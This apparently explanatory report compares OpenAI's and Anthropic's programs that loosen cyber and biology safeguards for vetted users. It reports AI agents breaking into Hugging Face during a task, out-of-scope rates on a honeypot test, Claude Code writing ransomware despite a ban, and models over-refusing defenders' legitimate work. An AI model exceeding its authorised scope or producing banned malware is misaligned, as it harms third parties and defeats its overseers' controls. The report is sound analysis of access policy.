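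| **Daybreak Blue** | Reduced refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Sorting reported flaws, analysing malware, responding to break-ins, testing patches | Adults with an eligible paid plan; organisations | Individuals need an identity check and a physical security key; organisations have separate requirements |
| **Daybreak Red** | GPT-5.6-Cyber, plus reduced refusals on general models, including Astra | Penetration testing, red teaming, writing and testing exploits | Businesses and other organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls |
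| **Red with GPT-6 Cyber approval** | GPT-6 Cyber, plus everything in Red | As for Red | Red customers that OpenAI approves for this model | A security setup that OpenAI verifies; automated requests must come from approved networks |

OpenAI made physical security keys compulsory for individual members in the autumn. A key is a small device the member needs to log in, so a thief who steals only the password cannot get into the account. The keys do not protect against an approved user who misuses the model.

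After OpenAI approves an organisation, an administrator there chooses which employees or projects get the new permissions. On most newer models, the user must also switch Daybreak on before the safeguards loosen. An approved company can therefore arrange for the model to refuse fewer requests only for its security team.

Customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell access or build it into a product for others. Security companies that want to do so must join a separate partner scheme. Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco were among the partners in August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Customers must arrange zero data retention separately from Daybreak approval. Those who have it must also set up a feature called Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber.

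OpenAI can also apply stricter safeguards than its standard ones. According to its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

### One request at different levels

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how models responded to the same requests at the access levels that existed in May. One request was for a demonstration exploit for a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw had been public since December 2025.

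With ordinary safeguards, either OpenAI's systems flagged the chat as a possible security risk or GPT-5.5 declined and offered something safer, such as a tool to check whether a website ran an affected software version. The same model built a deliberately vulnerable server and a working exploit for it when used with trusted access.

A second request was to run the exploit against a live web address. This time GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack, tried it on a test server and reported that it had broken in.

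Nothing in the second request showed that the user owned the address or had permission to attack it. The two answers differed because of OpenAI's checks before granting access and the customer's promise to obey the law. NSO relied on similar promises from its customers, though OpenAI runs its models on its own servers and says it monitors their use.

A comparison from August shows the limits changing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a request for a tool to bypass a Mac's password protection and read Chrome's stored cookies. Cookies keep people logged in to websites, so a thief can use them to get into their accounts. A red team might want the tool so it can show a client what an intruder could take.

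GPT-5.6 Sol refused, both with ordinary safeguards and with Blue access, and so did GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model until then. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A customer that OpenAI approved for red teaming in June could therefore get help in August that the earlier model would have refused to give.

### How often the models refuse

OpenAI also measured how often each model would answer a set of advanced requests, such as linking several exploits, bypassing a login or gaining administrator privileges. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

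These percentages measure willingness, so they do not show that GPT-5.6-Cyber is about 60 times better at hacking than the model it came from. Results on OpenAI's other tests were mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working exploits on a test called ExploitGym, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. Sol scored higher on a second test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. Sol with Blue access also scored higher on the standard setting of ExploitBench, a harder exploit-writing test.

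The gap between 1.5% and 2.0% is small even though Blue access removes the automatic screening around GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model still refused almost everything in this test, most of its refusals of advanced requests must come from its training. OpenAI could not remove these refusals by switching off a filter, so it trained a separate model for Red customers.

Blue may still make a large difference to ordinary defensive work, because the test contained only advanced requests. In the May comparison, for example, trusted access was enough to get a demonstration exploit for a published flaw.

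### GPT-6 Cyber and the tests of staying in scope

GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for authorised vulnerability research. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

ExploitGym scores are hard to compare over time. In June, OpenAI reported a score of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to TestingCatalog, a site that tracks AI products. The model's successor scored 32.1%, yet OpenAI said in August that the successor did better. By then the company had moved ExploitGym to a new, more isolated setup, which probably explains the contradiction.

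In another test, RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and Astra with Blue access refused all of them. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, which suggests there were about 20. The result again reflects what the models are permitted to do as well as their skill, because Astra refused the tasks rather than failing them.

OpenAI also wanted the new model to be better at limiting its attacks to what the user had authorised. In July, agents running in OpenAI's test environments had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes ExploitGym Honeypot, a test that draws on that incident. The model gets a difficult task on a network that also has services made deliberately easy to break into. Attacking any of those services counts as a violation, even if it would help with the task.

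Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of scope in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added safety instructions, it observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

The improvement also matters for escalation. If a model strays from a customer's network into another one, that network's owner may mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack, and a foreign government might respond as if it were one.

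There are two reasons to be cautious about the figures. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* in The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that OpenAI also included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident in the model's training. If the training and the test were similar, the model may behave less well in unfamiliar situations. The test also doesn't cover users who lie about what they have permission to attack. If a customer falsely claimed permission to attack a hospital, the model could harm the hospital while staying within the stated scope.

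OpenAI has added safeguards against that kind of customer. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* lists checks on whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation, and limits on requests that could severely harm essential services. The industrial security company Dragos tested GPT-6 Cyber in a mock power plant, where the model found two previously unknown flaws in software for managing equipment that protects electrical circuits. OpenAI refined the safeguards after the test.

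All the scores in this comparison come from OpenAI, and IBTimes Australia noted that independent verification was limited. The best outside support comes from flaws found in real software. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity, and Mozilla has fixed many of them. They also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

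OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most cyber tasks. Irregular, an AI security company that tested both, found them broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks. Red customers without approval for GPT-6 Cyber may therefore lose fairly little, since they can already use Astra with fewer refusals.

### The Critical threshold

OpenAI rates its models' most dangerous abilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. The top two ratings are High and Critical. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber High for hacking, and it rates Astra and GPT-6 Cyber Critical.

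In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. According to Engadget, the Critical threshold includes developing working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels", and planning and carrying out new kinds of attack, from start to finish, against well-defended targets.

Evidence from outside OpenAI confirms a large increase in ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on current commercial software and hardware in which no flaws had been planted. Astra completed 63% of the easy tasks, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

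In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a harder simulated company network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Astra took over the network in all 11 runs that finished and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute had started the models further inside the network than it intended, so the result is better evidence of what they can do after getting in than of whether they could get in.

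Riley reports that neither Astra nor GPT-6 Cyber got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own tests. The Critical rating therefore looks partly precautionary, especially for the second ability.

Because of the rating, OpenAI paused work on Astra, delayed its release to add safety tests, and limited who could use it. Business customers in Daybreak got the model first, on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users were to get a version with more safeguards, according to The Star's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra model with cyber guardrails* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI reserved the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

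The change affected Blue customers most. In August, Blue access reduced refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best general model. In November, it reduced refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on Astra, which Blue customers can use only with the same safeguards as everyone else.

OpenAI's help page states this limit without giving a reason. The most likely reason is the Critical rating, because a mistaken approval does more damage if the model is stronger, and Blue accepts individuals after lighter checks than Red. But the limit also covers GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol, so OpenAI may just be opening its newer models to Red customers first.

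In August OpenAI said that approved individuals as well as organisations could have Red access. By 21 November individuals could no longer apply, although some still had access as an exception. An independent researcher can pass every check OpenAI offers to individuals and still not qualify for reduced refusals on Astra. The principle of opening access through objective checks now applies fully only to OpenAI's less capable models.

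### What defenders object to

Security workers had complained about refusals before Blue existed. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported in August 2026 that the leading AI models refused many of them at high rates. Hugging Face's staff could not use such models while responding to the July break-in, according to Alex Goller of the security company Illumio. Goller said Blue would close that gap, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

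Since then, the complaint has shifted to Blue itself. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA, some researchers say Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

OpenAI replies that it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue customers. In the meantime, it advises them to use GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna. On 5 November it also extended early testing of Astra for defensive work, through Blue, to more organisations and individual researchers. On 21 November the help page still listed Astra with ordinary safeguards under Blue, so those testers appear to be exceptions.

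In *Daybreak*, OpenAI also promises defenders $1 billion in subsidised access over six months. Local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, charities and open-source maintainers can register for it. The subsidy does not change which requests a Blue customer's model refuses.

OpenAI also pays for some repairs. By early October, Patch the Planet, its project to fix open-source software, had identified 858 possible flaws and produced 263 patches. Maintainers had accepted 143 of these, only about one for every six possible flaws. The patches protect people who would never qualify for Daybreak.

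The researchers' complaint is weakest for reviewing code and testing patches, which Blue allows on fairly recent models. It is stronger for people who must exploit a new flaw to prove it is dangerous, since GPT-5.6 Sol refused 98% of advanced requests even with Blue access. Their disadvantage against attackers depends on how well unrestricted open-weight models write exploits. If those models are much weaker than GPT-6 Sol, attackers gain little from using models that don't refuse, but the disadvantage will grow as open-weight models improve unless OpenAI gives Blue users access to its stronger models.

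## What Anthropic asks of security teams that apply for access

Anthropic asks applicants for specific documents and security settings, while OpenAI names four broad factors that decide who gets its less restricted models. Anthropic also caps the number of users in the upper two of its three access tiers. Its help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), lists these rules, which are described here as of 2 December 2026 unless another date appears.

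### From one level of access to three

The program began in April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with classifiers that scan each request for signs of hacking. The classifiers also blocked some legitimate work. AppSec Santa (2026), a one-person research practice, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to explain a malicious program that searched for the login tokens of AI coding assistants, including Claude Code itself. The tool refused and linked to an application form. The researcher applied at noon, had approval by 3:27 p.m., and then got a full answer to the same question.

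At that time there was only one level of access. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page from July, divided risky requests into two groups. Approved users could get help with "high risk dual use" work, such as exploiting flaws, but could not use the program to unlock "prohibited" work, such as writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay.

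On 6 October Anthropic merged the program with Project Glasswing and created three tiers, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Every tier includes the same models, which by December included Claude Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic loosens the safeguards more in some tiers than in others. An independent researcher can therefore use Anthropic's strongest hacking model, although Anthropic still blocks many requests. By contrast, OpenAI doesn't reduce GPT-6 Astra's refusals for individuals.

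| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted work** | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| **Who may apply** | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
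| **User limit** | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| **Security controls** | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks, rules on API keys | As for Red Team, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| **Evidence** | Identity or business verification; a description of the work | Business verification; proof of testing work, which varies by applicant | Business verification; authority to test such systems; a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
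| **Target review time** | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

People who only review code, patch known problems or sort security alerts do not need to apply. Anthropic bans some activity in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service until it stops working
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
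- any request that states a malicious purpose

An attacker can get around the last ban by not mentioning their purpose. The other bans cover acts that software has some chance of detecting. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that even Red Team customers face real-time blocks on deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems. The program also keeps the biology safeguards in place.

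### How much each tier unlocks

Anthropic measured the difference between the tiers with CyScenarioBench, a test of whether a model can plan and carry out multistage attacks. Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten challenges under each set of safeguards.

| Access | Attempts that the safeguards interrupted | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
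| **Defense** | 46 | 4 |
| **Red Team** | 0 | 34 |

The model succeeds 68% of the time with Red Team Access and 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). In this test, Red Team Access removed the whole effect of the safeguards. If Anthropic approves the wrong customer for that tier, little in the model itself will hinder an ordinary break-in, so the checks on the customer matter a great deal.

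Defense Access kept most of the protection, but four of the 50 attacks succeeded, and the safeguards may have interrupted some of the others only after the model had done useful work. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they cover a single model. Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3% on the same test, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so the tiers now give access to a model somewhat better at attacks than the one Anthropic tested in October.

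### A small testing firm applies

Suppose a penetration-testing firm called Larkfield Testing has six employees. It wants Claude to write working exploits, so it needs Red Team Access.

An administrator applies from the company's account with a company email address. She gives the company's legal name, address and registration number and shows her own passport. Anthropic may also ask her for a live selfie, which makes it harder to apply with somebody else's document. If someone uses the account for a crime, investigators can start from a real company and a real person, but Anthropic can't tell from these checks what either of them intends.

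Larkfield must then prove that it does the work it describes. An established testing firm needs only one credential in its own name, such as an accreditation from a body like CREST or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Larkfield has no such credential, so it must supply four other things.

Anthropic asks for **a business registration at least a year old**, which stops someone from setting up a shell company one week and applying the next. The rule also excludes honest start-ups less than a year old, and an attacker could get around it by waiting or by buying an older company.

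**Public information about its testing services.** Anthropic can compare this with the application. Alone it is weak evidence, because anyone can build a website.

Anthropic asks for **at least two testers with certificates in offensive security**. The certificates show skill, which reduces the risk that a clumsy test damages a client's systems. Certified testers also have careers to lose if they misuse their access. However, a skilled tester who turns dishonest is more dangerous than an unskilled one.

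Larkfield can show recent client work by sending a client reference, or a redacted statement of work or test report, from the past 12 months. This is the best evidence of purpose in the list, since it suggests that someone else has trusted the firm to attack their systems. A reference is probably harder to fake than a redacted document.

Anthropic wants evidence it can check itself, such as an entry in a public certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. One recent CVE credit would have let Larkfield skip all four items. That seems generous, because a credit shows that a firm found a flaw, and usually that it reported the flaw responsibly, but not that the firm has clients. Credits are probably also getting easier to earn as AI models find more flaws.

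A company that tests its own systems must instead show that it has a serious security program, for instance with a current certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. It must also name its team's leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show that the team is qualified. Advance approval guards against employees attacking a system on their own initiative and calling it a test.

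Larkfield next attests that it has the required security controls. Phishing-resistant logins and company accounts make it harder for an outsider to take over an approved account. Company devices keep the work off home computers that may carry malware. Outbound network controls limit which systems the firm's machines can reach, which would help contain a tester or model that strayed from the target. Background checks are meant to screen out dishonest employees.

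An attestation is only a promise, though Anthropic's software does check some settings. A workspace, the part of an account that holds the permissions, stays inactive until its settings meet the rules. But the software can hardly confirm that Larkfield checked an employee's background. Help Net Security reported in October that applicants must provide proof of their controls, but the help page asks only for the attestation.

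The review should take about two weeks. If Larkfield qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that while it waits.

After approval, the administrator puts the permissions in a separate workspace and adds her testers. She may add only members of the team named in the application, so a salesperson cannot join. Administrators count towards the limit of 75 people, and if an organisation exceeds it, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. The cap hardly affects a firm of six, but at a large company it reduces the number of people who could misuse the model or lose a password.

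### Why the firm needs a second approval

Larkfield can now use Claude to attack its own systems, but not yet to do paid work for clients. The first approval covers internal use, meaning work on the firm's own code, products and infrastructure. It also covers independent work under a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies reward outsiders who report flaws. Work for clients is external use, and each service or product needs its own approval.

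The first approval addresses the risk that Anthropic can't trust Larkfield, and the second addresses the risk from what Larkfield passes on to clients Anthropic has never checked. Anthropic recognises three forms of external use, one of which it opened between the October and December versions of its rules. The October column comes from the copy of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that was online on 24 October.

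| Form | Who directs the model | What the client receives | 24 October | 2 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Managed service** | The approved firm's staff | Finished work, reviewed by the staff | Open | Open |
| **Constrained product** | The product; clients can use it but not direct the model | Results, but not the model's raw output | Closed | Open for Defense Access only |
| **Unconstrained product** | The client, or any other arrangement outside the first two | Possibly the model's own answers | Closed | Closed |

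The split has the same rationale as the design of Claude Security, which keeps customers from steering the model directly. If Larkfield built a chatbot on its Red Team permissions, a stranger could ask for an exploit and receive one. Anthropic's checks on Larkfield's registration, certificates and staff would not help, because the stranger would be giving the instructions. In a managed service, the stranger has to ask a human tester, who can refuse and has a reputation to protect.

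A constrained product has no such person in the middle, so its design has to prevent misuse. This is probably why Anthropic started with defensive products. A malicious client can do little with a tool that returns only patches, whereas one that returned exploits would be dangerous even if the client had very little control over it.

Larkfield applies for a managed service. It explains how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive. It also names a security contact and the company officer who signs off. The review takes about a week. If Larkfield serves clients before approval, Anthropic can remove it from the program.

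A criminal could still hire Larkfield to test somebody else's network by showing the firm a forged authorisation. In October Anthropic limited managed services to systems that the client owns or operates, but it relies on Larkfield to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks and establish who owns the systems. Careful testing firms already ask for proof of authorisation, since breaking into a system without permission is a crime. Even so, Anthropic does not see the client's papers, and it learns of a bad decision only if its monitoring detects it or a victim reports it.

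### The US government's part in Specialized Access

Specialized Access, the tier with the fewest safeguards, is for testing systems whose failure could endanger lives or markets, such as power grids, flight operating systems, telecom networks and the systems that move money between banks. Running such a system is not enough to qualify. Anthropic steers most operators of critical infrastructure towards Defense Access, because protecting a power station rarely requires the most dangerous attack techniques.

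Anthropic reviews every application to this tier together with the US government. The government may know things that a company cannot find out, such as that an applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service. Involving officials early also benefits Anthropic, because a customer they have already examined is less likely to cause a dispute like the one in June, when the Commerce Department overrode Anthropic's choice of customers and all of them lost Mythos 5.

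Anthropic does not explain which agency takes part, what it looks for or whether it can veto an applicant. A British grid operator's red team, for example, would have to satisfy a foreign government without being able to read its standards. In October Anthropic said it was working with officials to make more organisations eligible, inside and outside the United States.

Members of Project Glasswing went straight into this tier and needed no new approval for the models they already used. Anthropic had chosen many of them because an attack on their software would harm many people. That is a good reason to protect them but a weak one for letting them rehearse attacks on a power grid. New applicants must list the tasks they cannot do with Red Team Access. A Glasswing member that only scans its own code has the loosest safeguards even though it may have no such tasks to list.

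The joint review also affects how other governments see the tier. A rival government would see an American company offering a tool for attacking power grids to a short list of customers that the US government helped choose. It could reasonably suspect that some of those customers were preparing attacks, even if they all tested only their own countries' systems. Government vetting may therefore make misuse less likely but suspicion more likely, which is a common problem in security dilemmas.

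### Stricter logins from 15 December

All these checks establish who the customer is at the time of the application, but they offer little protection if somebody else can use the account later. Anthropic's approval applies to accounts. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a September email to one applicant, Anthropic wrote that it had adjusted the safeguards on the accounts it listed. Anyone who breaks into one of those accounts also gets the looser safeguards.

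From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require Defense Access members to use a login that resists phishing. Until then, they may use any multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. That proof can be a code sent by text message, which a fake website can trick a user into entering. A physical security key, for example, resists phishing because it checks the website's address and does not work on a fake site.

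The other change restricts API keys, which are long passwords that let a program use an account without a person logging in. Anyone who copies a key from a laptop or from carelessly published code can use it until it expires. Defense Access now allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it allows none. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes the replacement the company recommends. The customer's software proves its identity through the customer's own login system and receives a credential that expires soon afterwards, so a stolen copy is useful only briefly.

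Red Team customers already need phishing-resistant logins, but the rule on their keys is unclear. In one part of the help page, Anthropic asks them to replace keys every seven days, and in another it asks them to turn keys off.

Better logins matter most for Defense Access because that tier accepts individuals and has no default limit on users. On a Team plan, one approval covers every user in the organisation. But better logins only keep outsiders out of customers' accounts. The people who reached Mythos Preview in April reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's own contractors, and rules for customers do not cover contractors.

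### What Anthropic decides for itself

Anthropic can reject an applicant that has all the listed evidence, and it warns that meeting the description "doesn’t guarantee approval". It also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days. In July Anthropic said it expected to turn away some eligible applicants by mistake, and offered a form for appeals.

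In October Anthropic also listed reasons why an organisation might not get access. These included failed verification, work outside the program's defensive purpose, and the risk that someone might divert the capability or compel the organisation to hand over its access. A company in a country whose government can order it to cooperate might be refused for that last reason, even if its staff are honest. Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because such customers are more likely to pass the capability on or use it for something else.

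NSO Group sold Pegasus only to customers of that kind. Of the rules either AI developer has published, this one comes closest to the concern behind the sufficiency principle, since a rival state has most to fear from a foreign army or spy agency having a hacking model. But the rule is a matter of degree, and government red teams can still apply. They must name their team's leader, confirm that someone authorises each test in advance and show that the team is qualified. None of this would reveal whether the same agency also breaks into foreign networks. The list of reasons was no longer on the help page by 2 December, so applicants cannot tell whether Anthropic still uses it.

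Applicants' opinions of the original program differed. AppSec Santa thought Anthropic had been right to block the first request and was pleased to get an answer within hours. Helton (2026), who does red-team work, was less favourable in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. Anthropic approved him within a few days in April, and he wrote that the verification "wasn’t exactly robust". Anthropic had told him that ransomware was still off limits, but Claude Code wrote some for him.

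The October rules address the first of Helton's complaints for Red Team Access, which now requires substantial evidence from applicants. They address it less well for Defense Access, which still depends on an identity check, a description of the work and a promise about security, with a decision due in two days. The ransomware is a different problem, because application requirements can't make a ban effective if the classifiers miss the request. That was one person's experience with an older model, and Anthropic has since changed its safeguards.

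Helton also compared the program to the know-your-customer rules for banks, which American law holds responsible for some of what their customers do with money. He could not tell whether Anthropic wanted to prevent harm or to protect itself in court if an attacker used its models. Both aims would lead to similar checks at first, but a company worried about lawsuits might do less monitoring after approval, since monitoring costs more and could reveal misuse the company would prefer not to know about.

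In June, before the new tiers existed, Axios raised the broader objection that selective access makes AI companies a new centre of power in cybersecurity, because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic's published rules partly answer this objection, because firms can at least see what to prepare. But the rules still favour firms with a public record, so a testing firm founded six months ago, with good people but no CVE credit, has to compete for clients against rivals that have a model that can write exploits.

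## How biologists get access to restricted capabilities

AI developers run separate access programs for biology, and approval for hacking work doesn't give a customer access to them. In biology, honest scientists often need the same help as somebody building a weapon. Work that could serve either medicine or a weapon is called dual-use. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can develop only by growing the pathogen.

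### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it blocked almost every question about biology. Users complained that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped halfway through a task.

Anthropic narrowed the block in August. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. Fable 5 would still pass dual-use requests, including questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, to another model, Claude Opus 5. The company admitted that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

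A researcher who asks a long series of questions may get some answers from one model and some from the other. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a vendor's guide, therefore advises laboratories to record the exact model, the time and every switch between models, so that others can reproduce the work.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government, gives approved researchers access to biology capabilities that are blocked in Fable. These researchers use a Mythos model instead. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the Mythos safeguards as designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, so Anthropic adjusts the safeguards for approved users rather than removing them all.

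In early September the program was invitation-only. By 25 November Anthropic was telling life sciences researchers they could apply, and was offering vetted organisations its newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic had been exempting some customers from its biology safeguards since at least May 2025. At that time it vetted them by hand, looking at whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its information. Those criteria would help exclude a sham company or one that might let an intruder into its account, but none directly covered biosafety, the precautions that stop a pathogen from infecting staff or escaping from the laboratory.

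Approved customers must normally let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. This may deter drug companies, whose prompts can reveal unpublished compounds. Anthropic plans to offer automated monitoring of data that stays on the customer's own systems. Until then, eligible security customers who already have zero data retention can use Mythos 5.2 on those terms, but Anthropic has announced no such exception for life scientists.

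How much a scientist gains from approval depends on the field. On a general test of scientific research, Anthropic reported 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for the public Fable 5.2, and attributed the gap to Fable's safeguards. Approval would make little difference to a physicist, but it matters much more to someone designing binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target and are useful as drugs. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing binders from scratch. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6%, but only without its safeguards, so the ability Anthropic is restricting is not unique to its Mythos models.

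Anthropic also has a commercial interest in drug development. Its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) lists six research partners, including Bristol Myers Squibb, and describes the company's own drug programs, some of them for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Anthropic has bought a biotechnology start-up for about $400 million in stock and built a laboratory for physical experiments, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. A biotech company that was denied access could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic saw it as a risk or as a competitor. Anthropic says its own programs are in areas that drug companies find financially unattractive, which should limit the overlap with other companies' work.

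### OpenAI's routes for biologists

OpenAI has one route for access to its ordinary models and another for a specialised one. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use the ordinary models for legitimate biological work. Applicants must describe their organisation and what they intend to do.

The specialised model is GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI calls its most capable for life sciences research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, companies with an Enterprise or Business agreement can request it, and laboratories at American universities can apply through a separate academic plan. A university laboratory in Britain would presumably need a commercial agreement. As with OpenAI's cyber program, buying a subscription does not guarantee access.

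The first principle for judging applicants in OpenAI's *Request access* is beneficial use, which requires an organisation to be doing legitimate scientific research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a program for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's governance, biosafety and security controls. It concedes that its standard safeguards cause a lot of friction for some researchers.

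| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who may apply** | Life sciences researchers; access goes to vetted organisations | Organisations; for GPT-Rosalind, Enterprise or Business customers and US university laboratories |
| **Evidence about the institution** | Legitimacy, compliance with policies, information security (criteria of May 2025) | Details of the organisation and its intended use; legitimate research |
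| **Biosafety** | Not among the criteria of May 2025 | Considered for special access |
| **What approval provides** | Mythos 5.2, with safeguards adjusted for life sciences work | Ordinary models for biological work, or GPT-Rosalind |
| **What stays in place** | Remaining safeguards; 30-day data retention by default | Safeguards against misuse; use limited to approved people |

Both companies mainly vet institutions. In cybersecurity, that would exclude many capable people who work alone, which is one reason both companies accept individuals for defensive work. It excludes fewer in biology, because serious experiments need premises, equipment and colleagues. But a respectable institution can still employ a dangerous person. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that a scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

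OpenAI also selects some users by purpose. Its *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of GPT-Rosalind for projects such as tracking outbreaks, modelling epidemics and developing medical countermeasures. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* calls the aim "defensive acceleration", meaning that the most advanced AI should give an advantage to the people building society's defences. The program combines differential access with a subsidy. It also avoids part of the dual-use problem, since a model of how an epidemic spreads through a city is much less useful to an attacker than a method for growing a virus.

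### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological danger. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, defines the lower one, CB-1. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use previously developed weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons.

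Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold. The model gave specific, usable information that saved even experts a lot of time, and it was good at combining knowledge from different fields. Anthropic considered the remaining risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible" with the model's safeguards in place.

In June, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stated that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. In August, the company explained Fable 5's strict safeguards by citing tests in which the model could give a would-be weapon maker help "they could not find anywhere else", as The Next Web reported.

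Similarly, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is rated High for biology if it could help novices create known threats, and Critical if it could help experts develop novel ones.

Access programs protect better against the CB-1 danger, which is help with a known weapon, than against the CB-2 danger, which is help with a novel one. Far more people could misuse help with a known weapon, but most of them would fail a check on their institution. The few who could use help with a novel weapon would have skills, money and probably a laboratory, so they would look a lot like the applicants these programs are meant to approve. They might also do more damage, because there would be no vaccine, test or stockpiled drug for the weapon.

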